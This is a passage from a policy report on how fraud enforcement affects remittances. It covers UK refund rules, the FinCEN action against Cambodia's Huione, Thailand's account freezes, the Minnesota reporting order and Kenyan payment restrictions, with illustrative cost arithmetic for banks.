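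The PSR notes that its published figures leave out international payments. If a Londoner pays a money transfer operator by bank transfer to send cash to a scammer in Lagos, the refund rule is unlikely to help, because the domestic payment went to a legitimate company and only the international payment went to a criminal. Customers who pay cash at the counter never use the payment systems that the rule covers. But some operators also offer accounts that receive domestic bank transfers, and they owe half the refund when stolen money arrives in one.

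Half-liability changed how British firms behaved. At the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments, that rate fell by 52 to 94 percent, according to Frontier Economics. Firms added payment holds, warnings and checks on incoming money, at an estimated cost of £44 million to £56 million a year. The regulator found no evidence that firms had left the market, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026).

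The cost varied between firms. One firm's refunds rose by the equivalent of 2.6 percent of revenue, and smaller firms said the expense was harder to absorb. Extra friction fell mainly on riskier payments and customers, and Frontier counted international payments as riskier. The study covers only the first year and did not examine whether banks had closed money transfer operators' accounts.

A bank that holds an operator's account could not respond as British firms did, because it can't see the individual payments they checked. If a law made the bank share the cost of refunds, it could charge the operator more, demand data on every sender, or close the account. The PIE task force suggests that banks look into checking their customers' customers, which would push them towards demanding sender data and raise their costs.

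### Adding fraud to the bank's sum

The illustrative operator's account left its bank a margin of $20,000 a year. Suppose this operator sends $50 million a year, like the one in the false-alarm example, that 0.02 percent of it is fraudulent, and that a new law makes the bank bear half the loss. The bank would then pay $5,000 a year in refunds.

| Case | Bank's refunds | Monitoring | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
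| No fraud liability | $0 | $70,000 | $20,000 |
| Bank bears half of the fraud | $5,000 | $70,000 | $15,000 |
| Fraud triples | $15,000 | $70,000 | $5,000 |
| Fraud triples and alerts raise monitoring cost by 20 percent | $15,000 | $84,000 | −$9,000 |
| Same, but the bank owes no refunds | $0 | $84,000 | $6,000 |

These numbers are illustrative. The last row comes closest to the law today, because none of the rules in the five places makes an operator's bank refund a deceived sender. Without that liability, the account is still worth keeping if fraud triples and monitoring costs rise 20 percent, but only barely. At $40 an hour, the extra $14,000 for monitoring pays for only about seven hours a week of answering victims' complaints and asking the operator about them.

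The bank's estimate of the chance of a penalty has a larger effect. If more fraud led the bank to double that estimate, as in the original example, the extra $30,000 in expected penalties would exceed the combined worst-case cost of refunds and extra monitoring. With a margin of $6,000, raising the estimate from 0.1 to 0.12 percent is enough to make the account unprofitable. If AI-enabled fraud alarms regulators or the banks' own managers, it could therefore lead banks to close accounts even when little of it passes through operators.

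The 0.02 percent has some basis in British data. Customers there lost £181 for every £1 million they sent by instant payment before the refund rule and £116 afterwards, or 0.018 and 0.012 percent. But those are domestic bank transfers, and the fraud reported to Western Union came to about 0.07 percent of the money it moved. At that rate, half the fraud on $50 million would cost $17,500, and the margin would shrink to $2,500 before any increase from AI.

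Nobody publishes fraud rates for individual remittance corridors, so a bank cannot look up whether the rate in the corridor its customer serves is closer to 0.01 or 0.1 percent. Banks don't disclose what they earn from operators' accounts or how much each alert costs them. The tripling is also a guess, because police counts of AI cases measure how often victims mention AI, not how much fraud it has added.

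A bank facing the worst case could also raise its price. To recover its original $20,000 margin, it would need to charge the operator another $29,000 a year, or about 12 cents on each of the operator's 250,000 transfers. Few customers would leave over 12 cents, though a small operator would again have to spread the cost over fewer transfers.

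## Southeast Asia: scam networks, Huione and frozen accounts, 2025–2026

Southeast Asia has both a fraud industry that worries banks worldwide and millions of families who depend on money from abroad. A correspondent bank could stop serving all of a country's banks because of the fraud. Governments have so far acted more narrowly. The United States cut one Cambodian financial group, Huione, off from American banks, and Thailand froze individual accounts that seemed to have handled stolen money.

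### The scam compounds

Criminal groups run many of the region's scams from guarded compounds, mostly in the border areas of Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Recruiters advertise fake jobs in technology or customer service. When the recruits arrive, managers take their passports and use debt, violence and threats to make them cheat strangers online, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*. UNICRI (2026), a United Nations crime research institute, cites an estimate of at least 300,000 workers, many of them trafficked. In one of the most common and lucrative schemes, a worker befriends or courts a stranger by text message, then persuades the victim to "invest" in cryptocurrency on a website the gang controls.

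The latest official estimate, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), puts losses from scams in 2025 at between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion, as reported in Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026). This covers victims' losses across the region rather than the compounds' takings. UNODC (2024) estimated losses of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023, but for a smaller area, so comparing the two does not show how fast the problem has grown. The closest figure for the compounds is an earlier UNODC estimate, reported by Blackburn (2025), which put scam centres' annual profits at just under $40 billion. The US government estimates that Americans lost at least $10 billion in 2024 to scams based in Southeast Asia, 66 percent more than the year before.

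UNODC found that the gangs use generative AI to write phishing messages, to fake faces and voices during live calls, and to translate conversations so they can target victims in many languages at once. UN News (2026) also reported that the networks clone voices. None of these sources estimates how much of the gangs' income comes from AI. The Treasury noted in June 2026 that compounds still sought recruits who spoke English, so translation software had not made English speakers unnecessary.

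After police raided the largest sites, some gangs moved to villas and others left the region. A UNODC analyst told reporters that none of the operations had stopped.

### The finding against Huione

Huione Group, based in Phnom Penh, ran several linked businesses. Huione Pay was a payment company with branches in five Cambodian cities, Huione Crypto was an exchange, and Haowang Guarantee was an online marketplace where merchants offered money laundering and other services to scammers. The analytics company Elliptic reported that goods on sale there included electronic shackles and electric batons, which scam compound operators could use on their workers.

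The United States acted against the group under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act. Under authority delegated by the Treasury, FinCEN can find that a foreign financial institution is "of primary money laundering concern". It needs reasonable grounds, not a criminal conviction, but it must consult the State Department and the Attorney General. It also considers how much legitimate business the institution does. FinCEN can then impose any of five "special measures". Four make US institutions collect or report more information, and the fifth bars or restricts correspondent accounts.

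In May 2025 FinCEN proposed a ban on Huione under the fifth special measure, and on 16 October it made the ban final in *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (2025). FinCEN found that Huione had received at least $4 billion in illicit proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025. It traced at least $37 million to North Korean cyber thefts and about $300 million to scams, together less than a tenth of the total. Part of the evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot check the whole sum. But Huione had admitted in 2024 that its customer checks were "seriously insufficient", and it had launched a digital currency that it advertised as impossible to freeze.

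Huione Pay's lawyers argued that the company was independent of Huione Group and had hired a consultancy to fix its controls. FinCEN gave them 14 extra days to respond, found that they had offered no evidence of independence, and refused a further extension. Huione Pay knew what it was accused of and could contest it, unlike the Somali operators whose banks had closed their accounts without alleging any wrongdoing.

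### What the cut-off did

Huione had no account with a US bank, so it reached dollars through foreign banks that did, or through banks that used those banks, an arrangement known as nesting. The rule, in force since 17 November 2025, therefore works mainly through these banks. US banks must screen payments for Huione's name and take reasonable steps not to process any that involve it. They must also warn any foreign bank they believe serves Huione not to let it use the foreign bank's US account. If the foreign bank still allows this, the US bank may have to close the account.

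In the Ohio example, a rule like this would stop dollars from reaching one payout company in Kenya. The Kenyan bank would keep its correspondent account, and other payout companies could still use it.

FinCEN expected little harm to legitimate payments because Huione handled a small share of the region's transactions and could continue in other currencies. It also expected most US firms to do little more than add a name to their screening software. There is little direct evidence of what then happened to ordinary Cambodian payments, and the known harm fell on Huione's own customers.

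On 1 December 2025, two weeks after the rule took effect, Huione Pay suspended operations and locked thousands of users out of their money, according to International Business Times UK's *Huione Pay Shutdown Strands Users Worldwide*. ICIJ's *Cambodian payment processor freezes customer funds before regulators shut it down* reported that a notice in Chinese on the office door offered to repay customers over 18 months if they bought the company's "high-yield financial products". The notice blamed a run on deposits and changes in the market.

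The American rule may have started the run, but South Korea had also imposed sanctions in November, and Cambodian journalists had just linked Huione to the company that was replacing it. It is also unclear which company owed the money. Cambodia's central bank announced on 3 December that it had revoked Huione Pay's licence in September 2024 and that the company had settled with its clients by June 2025, according to MLex's *Cambodia says Huione Pay license has been revoked* (2025). But FinCEN had found Huione Pay on the central bank's list of firms licensed at the end of December 2024. ICIJ relayed reports that the central bank was telling customers with frozen deposits to collect them from its office.

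The ban had less effect on cryptocurrency, which can move between wallets without a correspondent bank. Between 1 May and 17 June 2025, while the rule was still a proposal, more than $10 billion of transactions in Tether, a digital currency tied to the dollar, involved Huione's wallets. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, traced at least $634 million that moved from Huione to customer accounts at the exchanges Binance and OKX in the year to July 2025, some of it after FinCEN's May finding.

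### H-Pay and the successor rule

H-Pay Service PLC replaced Huione Pay. It incorporated in 2024 and appeared on the central bank's list of licensed firms in June 2025. By November, H-Pay signs had replaced Huione Pay's at the headquarters and several branches, and callers to a Huione hotline were being told to use the H-Pay app. One scam compound made payment through H-Pay compulsory. FinCEN's *Proposed Amendment to the Definition of Huione Group* (2026), issued in June, would extend the ban to H-Pay and any "successor entity", meaning anyone who replaces Huione by acquiring some or all of its assets or by carrying on its affairs under a new name.

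Eight months earlier, FinCEN had turned down similar suggestions from a member of the public, who wanted it to cover successors and any firm under Huione's direct or indirect control. FinCEN replied that the existing wording already covered successors, and that a control test would burden banks and lead them to misidentify firms. H-Pay's rise weakened the first argument, but the second still applies. A bank can screen for a name, but it can't easily tell whether a new payment firm in Phnom Penh has bought some of Huione's branches. FinCEN admitted that it did not know how many successors might appear, and asked for comments on the cost of naming them.

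This uncertainty could turn a ban on one firm into a wider withdrawal. Suppose a bank outside the United States carries dollar payments for ten Cambodian payment firms and earns a margin of $20,000 a year on each, or $200,000 in total. It estimates a 2 percent chance each year that one of them proves to be a Huione successor and the bank loses its New York account, which would cost it $15 million. The expected loss is $300,000 a year, so the bank would do better to drop all ten. If FinCEN published successors' names quickly enough to cut the chance to 0.5 percent, the expected loss would fall to $75,000 and the bank would keep them. The proposal allows FinCEN to publish such names but does not require it to.

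FinCEN (2026) extended the comment deadline to 2 August after a technical fault blocked electronic submissions. It does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Cambodia's central bank reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence in April, though FinCEN expected the group to continue under yet another name. In June the U.S. Justice Department announced the seizure of computer systems behind Huione's services (*Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure*, 2026). The U.S. Treasury has also sanctioned a rival marketplace, Xinbi Guarantee (*Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*).

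### Thailand's frozen accounts

Thailand's measures targeted mule accounts. The Bank of Thailand and Thai Bankers' Association (2024) announced that banks would act against the people behind mule accounts as well as the accounts themselves. Banks would draw the names from a shared fraud registry, so someone flagged by one bank could face restrictions at the others. An amended decree on technology crime took effect on 13 April 2025, according to the Thai SEC, the country's securities regulator. Kaohoon International described suspending accounts under the decree as an immediate way to trace and block stolen money.

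The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025) explained that the trouble began when police and banks widened their tracing to accounts that had received money from mule accounts. If a mule buys a bowl of noodles by scanning a QR code, the seller has no way of knowing that the money came from a mule account, and a trace that follows every payment will reach her as well as the next mule.

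By mid-September, complaints from shopkeepers and street vendors had spread across social media. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reported that the measures had caught thousands of innocent people and that long queues had formed at cash machines. Some vendors put up "cash only" signs. A government hotline took 600 to 700 calls in one morning, according to The Phuket Express' *Thai banks and central bank hold urgent meeting* (2025). The Bank of Thailand later attributed that month's unusually high cash withdrawals to fear of account freezes, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026).

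Banks flagged an average of 10,000 accounts a week in September, the central bank's assistant governor said in Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing*. *Stopping the getaway car*, a blog post by BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, reports 3 million suspensions in the first half of 2025, or about 115,000 a week, more than ten times the September rate. The two figures may not be counts of the same thing, and neither shows how many account holders were innocent. If they are comparable, the outcry arose because the freezes had reached ordinary traders rather than because freezes had increased.

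### How Thailand narrowed the freezes

On 14 September officials met the central bank, the police and the banks, and the authorities announced changes the next day. According to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025), banks would hold only the sum they had linked to fraud and leave the rest of the account usable. They would release innocent customers' money within four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days, and notify those affected. The authorities were also building a system to unblock innocent accounts without waiting for a complaint.

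If the noodle seller received a suspect payment of 60 baht, she would now lose access to 60 baht for a day at most, not her whole week's takings. Holding only the suspect amount can still cause problems. Some customers had found negative balances, according to MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025), probably because they had already spent the money the bank was trying to hold.

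The authorities made each freeze smaller and shorter but kept tracing stolen money. The Bank of Thailand warned that more people could have their accounts frozen as it tried to recover victims' money, according to Bangkok Post's *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025). Accounts that investigators confirmed as mules stayed blocked. Senate committees proposed further protection against wrongful freezes, and the central bank's binding guidelines on fraud took effect on 17 December. A regulation published in May 2026 set out how banks return frozen money to victims, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Establishes New Refund Process for Victims of Tech Crimes* (2026).

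### Workers from Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos

Most of Thailand's migrant workers come from these three countries, but there is too little evidence to say whether they lost accounts or ways to send money home. Press coverage of the freezes focused on Thai traders. The Phuket Express, a newspaper in a resort area, reported that many freezes on foreigners' accounts were unrelated to mules and resulted from problems with visas, SIM-card registration or addresses. Such checks could easily shut out a factory or farm worker whose permit had lapsed or whose phone was registered in someone else's name, but the newspaper did not mention migrant workers.

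Informal remittance agents would be especially likely to have their accounts frozen. Suppose an agent near Bangkok collects 5,000 baht by bank transfer from each of 50 Burmese workers, and a partner in Myanmar pays their families. The agent's account would look like a money mule's to the bank. If the bank froze it, 50 families would wait for their money, but the official count of frozen accounts would rise by only one. Thailand's published totals, even if complete, therefore could not show how much the freezes affected remittances.

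### Institution, account or class

| Target of the action | Example | What the authority or bank has to establish | Who is caught by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named institution | FinCEN and Huione | That this firm launders money | The firm's honest customers |
| An account | Thai banks and suspected mules | That stolen money passed through it | People who unknowingly received the money |
| A class of customers or a country | Banks and Somali money transfer operators | Only that the customer belongs to the class | Every honest customer in the class |

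Section 311 also covers whole countries, so FinCEN could have argued that Cambodia's controls were too weak for its banks to hold dollar accounts. It named Huione instead, which gave other Cambodian banks a way to keep their correspondents by avoiding that group. Banks can't offer their correspondents the same reassurance when the concern is an unspecified risk across a whole sector.

Victims' reports make narrow action against fraud possible, as they did against Western Union's agents. But criminals can escape narrow measures more easily, by changing a company's name or opening another account. Each time they succeed, banks and regulators have more reason to act against the whole class.

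Freezing a single remittance account can affect a whole class of customers. A money transfer operator's account may hold $500,000 that belongs to 2,500 senders. If investigators traced a stolen $1,000 to that account and froze the full balance, every sender would be affected, and the operator might be unable to pay its partners abroad. Under Thailand's revised approach, the bank would hold only the $1,000, and the other $499,000 could go through.

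## Minnesota: benefits fraud and pressure on money transmitters, 2025–2026

Federal officials are tracing money stolen from public benefit programmes in Minnesota, and the search has led them to the operators that Somali families use to send money home. Many of these operators lost bank accounts in 2011 and 2015. AI did not drive this fraud. The best-known scheme dates from the pandemic, before generative AI tools were widely available. The scandal still matters for remittances because it put pressure on operators before anyone had shown how much of the stolen money they carried.

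### Meals and Medicaid

In that scheme, restaurants and other sites sponsored by the nonprofit Feeding Our Future claimed federal money for children's meals. A federal jury convicted Salim Said, who owned one of the restaurants, on 21 counts related to wire fraud, money laundering, bribery and conspiracy. In late October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 30 years in prison for his part in a $49 million fraud, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Unveils Minnesota Fraud Crackdown as FBI Arrests Four* (2026). The same week, the FBI arrested four people over an alleged scheme to take $41 million from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Officials put the actual losses at $21.65 million.

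On 7 August 2026, FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) put the total cost of the benefits fraud to Minnesota at hundreds of millions of dollars, "if not over a billion", while the Treasury Department (2026) put it at "potentially billions".

### The reporting order

The Treasury announced its Minnesota measures on 9 January 2026. The main one was a geographic targeting order, which lets FinCEN demand extra records and reports from businesses in one area for up to 180 days at a time. The order covers Hennepin and Ramsey counties, which include Minneapolis and St. Paul. It first ran from 12 February to 10 August 2026, and FinCEN renewed it through 6 February 2027.

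FinCEN's renewed order, *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements on Certain Financial Institutions* (2026), applies to every bank and money transfer operator ("money transmitter" in US law) with an office in either county. They must report a transfer abroad of $3,000 or more if the sender gives an address in either county. US rules already required them to keep records of transfers of that size, but the order makes them send those records to FinCEN, with further details, by the end of the following month.

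| Detail | Banks | Money transfer operators |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Name, address, date of birth, phone, email and account number | The same, without the account number |
| Source of the money | Whether any came from a government contract or benefit, and whether an agency paid it to a business the sender partly or wholly owns | The same |
| Payment | Sender's account number | Whether the money came from cash, a cheque, a card or another source |
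| Route | Not required | Wire, cryptocurrency, ledger entry or other; for ledger entries settled abroad, whether couriers carry cash |

The ledger question concerns hawalas, in which an operator in Minneapolis records what it owes its partner abroad and settles the debt later. After banks closed their accounts, Somali operators kept their remittance corridor open by using cash couriers, and FinCEN is now asking about that method.

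Firms may generally rely on what the sender tells them, unless they know something that casts doubt on it. If $1,500 of a $3,000 transfer came from a benefit programme, the whole transfer counts. A public employee's wages do not count.

Filing an incomplete report violates the order. FinCEN says a firm unable to collect every detail "may consider declining" the transfer. The firm can write "not applicable" where a detail does not exist, but FinCEN's only example is a recipient, such as a company, that has no date of birth. It is unclear whether this would cover a grandmother in rural Somalia who has no email address. A cautious operator might refuse to send her $4,000, because a wilful violation can bring a civil penalty of $71,545 or more. If the operator earned $30 per transfer, a $71,545 penalty would cancel its earnings from almost 2,400 transfers.

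On 27 February FinCEN excused banks from reporting transfers by 16 categories of lower-risk sender, such as government bodies and regulated financial firms, and the renewed order keeps this exemption. Under FinCEN's guidance it depends on the sender and is open to any bank, although the Treasury described it as an exemption for "a subset of banks". *FinCEN actions in Minnesota reflect shifting approach to enforcement* (2026), by the law firm Davis Polk, explains that in August FinCEN did not extend a temporary concession that had limited banks to reporting information they already had to keep. Neither concession applied to operators.

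Reporting costs little for a sizable operator. Suppose it makes 250,000 transfers a year, one in 200 reaches $3,000, and each report takes 15 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour. The 1,250 reports would cost $12,500 a year, or 5 cents a transfer if spread over all customers.

The order adds even less work for the operator's bank, because it exempts transfers sent by financial institutions that have their own anti-money-laundering duties, including money transfer operators. When an operator has its bank wire a day's takings to Dubai, the bank has nothing to report under the order, so M barely changes in the bank's sum. The larger danger for operators is that other federal measures will lead banks to raise p, their estimate of the chance of a penalty.

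### Notices, letters and alerts

In January FinCEN also sent notices of investigation to four money services businesses in Minnesota. FinCEN's announcement, *Secretary Bessent Announces Initiatives to Combat Rampant Fraud in Minnesota*, does not name them and describes them only as providing financial services outside the formal banking system. Davis Polk gives hawala networks as an example. A notice is a request for information and is not an accusation, and FinCEN does not appear to have announced any results. The tax authorities said they were also auditing financial institutions they suspected of helping to launder the money.

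These measures were part of a wider series.

| Date | Measure | Stated concern |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Order to report small cash transactions near the Mexican border | Drug cartels |
| November 2025 | Alert to money services businesses | Transfers involving people without legal status |
| December 2025 | Operation against more than 100 businesses near the border | Cartel money laundering |
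| January 2026 | Minnesota order, four notices and an alert on child nutrition fraud | Benefits fraud |
| June 2026 | Advisory to banks and wider sharing of customer data | Unauthorised work and payroll tax fraud |
| October 2026 | Alert on payments directed by overseas agents | Hidden recipients |

FinCEN announced the border operation on 22 December 2025, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. It used software to analyse more than a million reports of large cash transactions and about 87,000 reports of suspicious activity. The analysis led to six notices of investigation, dozens of referrals to the tax authorities and more than 50 compliance letters to businesses that might be breaking the rules (Caballero, Connor and colleagues, 2026, *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus on Escalating AML Enforcement*).

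The border reporting order affected ordinary customers more than the Minnesota order does. It originally required reports on cash transactions of $200 or more, the size of a typical remittance, compared with the usual threshold of $10,000. According to Buchalter (2026), a law firm that represented trade associations in the litigation, federal courts in California and Texas barred FinCEN from enforcing the order against some businesses, and FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 in September 2025. Newsroom America reported that FinCEN renewed the order for parts of New Mexico and Texas from 3 September 2026.

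In November 2025, FinCEN asked money services businesses to watch for suspicious transfers involving people without legal status, as ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN issues alert on money transfers tied to illegal immigration* (2025) reported. FinCEN (2025) put remittances from the United States at more than $72 billion in 2024 and acknowledged that the vast majority were legitimate. Analysts quoted in *FinCEN Targets Undocumented Migrants in Latest Advisory* said the alert appeared to contradict earlier guidance and could expose migrants to detention or deportation.

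The October 2026 alert matters most to the banks that hold operators' accounts. It describes an overseas agent telling a US money services business to pay a separate foreign company, supposedly the agent's supplier or partner. The bank handling the payment may know little about the agent, the final recipient or the purpose, according to IANS's *US warns of risks in overseas money transfers* (2026). Somali operators have long settled accounts in a similar way, by paying for traders' imports, so a compliance officer could read the alert as describing an ordinary hawala.

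When FinCEN published the alert, it said financial institutions had reported more than $8 billion in potentially suspicious payments of this kind between 2021 and 2025. The total covers payments through US-based businesses in general, not just those in Minnesota. EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026) explains that it can include failed attempts, lawful payments and the same money reported more than once, and that FinCEN did not count individual payments. Even the full $8 billion averages $1.6 billion a year, about 2 percent of the remittances sent from the United States in 2024.

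FinCEN also warned institutions against assuming that all money services businesses carry the same risk, but checking each business takes time. If an operator sends 250 settlement wires a year and the alert leads its bank to spend an extra hour, at $40, finding out who is behind each wire, the extra $10,000 would halve the illustrative account's $20,000 margin. Two extra hours per wire would eliminate the margin.

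### The Treasury's case and its critics

The Treasury argues that thieves moved part of the money abroad and that investigators need to see where it went. The order lets FinCEN compare records that previously stayed in individual firms' files. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called it a critical tool for tracing criminal networks that take taxpayers' money overseas.

The reporting threshold supports the Treasury's position. Abdulaziz Sugule, chair of the Somali American Money Service Association, told the left-leaning site Truthdig that most people send only $450 to $500 a month (*Feds Making It Harder for Immigrants to Send Money to Family*). At $500 a month, someone would have to send six months' money at once to trigger a report. The exceptions are the few who send $10,000 to $20,000 so that relatives can start a business and no longer need monthly support.

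Sugule was more worried that Bessent's remarks would frighten people out of sending money at all. The order does not mention Somalis, but the Treasury headed a January press release "Takes Decisive Action Against Somali Fraud in Minneapolis". In November, The Rio Times' *Report Says Miller Pushed Agencies on Somalis* (2026) described a US news investigation, which reported that Stephen Miller, a senior White House aide, had pressed at least five federal agencies to act on Minnesota's Somalis. The White House said the aim was to stop fraud.

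John Hurley, the Treasury's undersecretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, had raised concerns about the project with Bessent, according to a Washington Post article based on anonymous sources and cited by Truthdig. Career officials reportedly considered the project "clumsy", a poor way to find fraud and a misuse of resources that looked like a partisan attack. Julie Siegel, a Treasury official in the Biden administration, said the order could affect everyone in the Twin Cities and that using such orders so broadly would weaken a tool investigators need.

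The order is also easy to avoid, since a thief can send $2,900 or lie about where the money came from. The order may therefore help investigators more with people they already suspect than with finding new suspects, although a false answer could be useful evidence in court.

### Money reaching Somalia

In its published explanation, FinCEN said that "a portion" of the stolen money was laundered overseas, but gave no amount or country. Its January alert on child nutrition fraud, which drew on prosecutions from 2023 and 2025, is more specific about methods, which Caballero and colleagues list as bank wires to individuals and shell companies, purchases of digital assets, cashier's cheques, and international transfers through money services businesses that were supposedly personal remittances. Some fraudsters therefore seem to have used remittance channels, but the list does not show how much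 they sent or where.

The evidence for the most serious allegation, that benefits money reached al-Shabaab, is weaker. Truthdig traces the allegation to an article in a right-wing journal and calls it unsubstantiated. It also says that convicted and indicted fraudsters have shown no inclination to send their gains to Somalia, but gives no figures for where the money went. The October alert discusses organisations with links to terrorist financing but does not give the share of the $8 billion, if any, that involved them. Bessent has said that the Treasury traced the money, but he has not said where it went.

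Whether such a leak would be large depends on which remittance total it is compared with. Suppose thieves stole $1 billion over five years and sent a tenth of it to Somalia. That would be $20 million a year, a little over 1 percent of the $1.73 billion that Truthdig reports Somalis abroad sent home in 2023, but about 9 percent of the $215 million a year that Orozco and Yansura estimated came from the United States. A bank serving only the American end of the corridor would have more reason to worry than the worldwide total suggests.

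### Operators' accounts and flows since January

As of early December 2026, no bank appears to have publicly closed a Minnesota operator's account in response to the order, and the press has reported no such closure. This is only weak evidence that none has happened. US regulators let banks choose whether to explain a closure, as long as they don't reveal that they have filed a suspicious-activity report (Pratt 2026, *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*). An operator might also keep quiet to avoid alarming customers or other banks.

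However, account closures on the scale of 2011 or 2015 would have been hard to hide, because the chairman of the operators' association speaks to the press. The operators may also have fewer bank accounts left to lose, since the Somali operators GAO interviewed for its 2018 report had already turned to couriers.

There are no published figures on whether families are sending less. FinCEN receives monthly reports of transfers of $3,000 or more but has not released totals, which would leave out most family remittances. Any fall in remittances would also be hard to attribute to the order, because a large immigration enforcement operation began in Minnesota in December 2025. Truthdig reported that fear of detention was keeping people away from Karmel Mall, a centre of Somali business in Minneapolis. People who stay at home or lose work have less to send, regardless of what their money transmitter's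 bank does.

FinCEN may use such orders in other states, since Bessent has suggested that further "state-by-state" action could follow. But in November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to lower the nationwide threshold for collecting information on cross-border transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

### Consumer accounts

There is no public sign that banks have dropped Minnesota's money transmitters, but they have closed many consumers' accounts. Berry (2026) reported on 24 June, in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, that more than 20,000 people across the United States had abruptly lost accounts in recent months. The experts she cited believed banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies.

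In May President Trump signed an executive order telling banks to look more closely at customers' citizenship, though it did not explicitly require them to collect citizenship information. On 12 June the Treasury let banks share information about suspected customers in real time and widened the grounds for sharing it. One possible flag is an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN), which people who cannot get a Social Security number use to pay tax. Many undocumented workers have one, as ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026) reported.

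An advisory issued the same month linked these numbers to payroll tax fraud, in which employers use shell companies to pay unauthorised workers off the books. Financial institutions reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity of this kind in 2025, according to the Treasury Department. The shell companies were often unregistered money services businesses, which gives banks another reason to be wary of such businesses in general.

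Bessent said the advisory did not ask banks to "become immigration officers". Nicholas Anthony of the libertarian Cato Institute replied that the administration was trying to get as close to that as possible. The National Consumer Law Center's guide *What States & Local Governments Can Do to Support Immigrants' Financial Stability* (2026) warned that banks may refuse or close some immigrants' accounts because of their status. It urged states to make clear that banks can accept customers with taxpayer numbers.

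The link to immigration policy remains an inference. Many of the closures probably came before the June guidance, so it cannot explain them all, and the 20,000 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts banks close in an ordinary year. Banks were also under pressure to keep accounts open. *DOJ subpoenas banks in widening Trump campaign against debanking* (Ni, 2026) reports that earlier in June, federal prosecutors had demanded data on account closures as part of the administration's campaign against "debanking", or closing accounts for reasons it considers unfair.

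These closures can reduce remittances even if operators keep their own accounts and the corridor stays open. A migrant who loses her account can no longer pay by debit card in an app, so she has to take cash to a counter, where a 1 percent federal tax has applied since January.

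## Kenya: payment firms restrict service, 2026

The account closures in the United States affected migrants who send money, whereas the customers who had trouble in Kenya in mid-2026 were mostly people who receive it. Between June and August, reports emerged that four digital payment companies, PayPal, Hurupay, Wise and Sendwave, had restricted service to Kenyan users. None is a conventional high-street bank. The press linked the restrictions to money laundering, but only PayPal is known to have given that kind of reason.

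### Kenya on the grey list

The FATF put Kenya on its grey list in February 2024 and kept it there after a review in June 2026. Kenya was still on the list in October, according to Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

In June the FATF listed seven tasks Kenya still had to finish, including closer supervision of banks and other firms, better records of who owns companies and trusts, and more money-laundering prosecutions. None of them mentions remittances or fraud. *Kenya seeks EU support to exit financial crime watchlists* (Njaaga) reports that Kenya counts 13 of 21 deficiencies as addressed. *CBK moves to ban shell banks in fresh money laundering crackdown* (Ngugi) reports that the central bank has proposed a ban on shell banks, which exist only on paper. The legal scholar Joy Malala, in allAfrica's *Nigeria and Kenya Have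 a Money Laundering Problem* (2026), suggests that new laws may not fix poor cooperation between Kenya's own agencies, an area in which its last evaluation rated it non-compliant.

The European Union's list has more direct legal force than the FATF's. The EU added Kenya in 2025, and EU firms must apply enhanced checks to business with Kenyan clients. A commentator quoted in The Star's *Wash–wash gangs on spot as Kenya fights grey listing tag* (2025) warned that Kenyan institutions handling remittances could lose foreign partners.

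### What the four firms did

The Kenyan newspaper Business Daily first reported much of the story, and bne IntelliNews summarised that reporting on 19 August in *Sendwave, Wise restrict Kenya transfers amid heightened AML scrutiny* (2026).

| Firm | Reported | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal | June | Froze money in some accounts and permanently blocked others | Customers had not supplied documents |
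| Hurupay | July | Ended dollar services in Kenya and removed it from its list of countries | None known |
| Wise | July onwards | Told at least one customer that the account could no longer send or receive money and would close in October | None |
| Sendwave | August | Suspended its wallet in Kenya and advised users to withdraw their balances | "Technical difficulties" |

PayPal's case is the best documented. Busuru (2026), in *Kenyan freelancers and small businesses locked out of earnings*, reported that the company was enforcing a worldwide anti-money-laundering programme. It asks flagged customers for identification, bank statements, work contracts and a utility bill that proves their address. The utility bill is hard to supply because Kenya has no standard system of street names and postcodes like those in Europe or North America, and many people describe their home by a nearby landmark.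 PayPal usually holds money for up to 21 days but can hold it longer, and customers who have not complied after 180 days may lose their account permanently. PayPal doesn't publish how many accounts it has in each country, so nobody outside the company knows how many Kenyans it has restricted.

Hurupay, which now trades as Kolan, is a much smaller company. Three Kenyans founded it in 2023 and incorporated it in the US state of Delaware. It gave customers virtual accounts in dollars, euros and sterling and let them convert the money into cryptocurrency. Its withdrawal cut off freelancers' pay from overseas clients as well as money from friends and family abroad, according to Mwanaspoti's *US crypto firm exits Kenya amid anti-money laundering scrutiny*.

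Wise's restrictions may not have been entirely new. Dawan Africa's *Remittances in East Africa* mentions user reports of limits on new Kenyan accounts.

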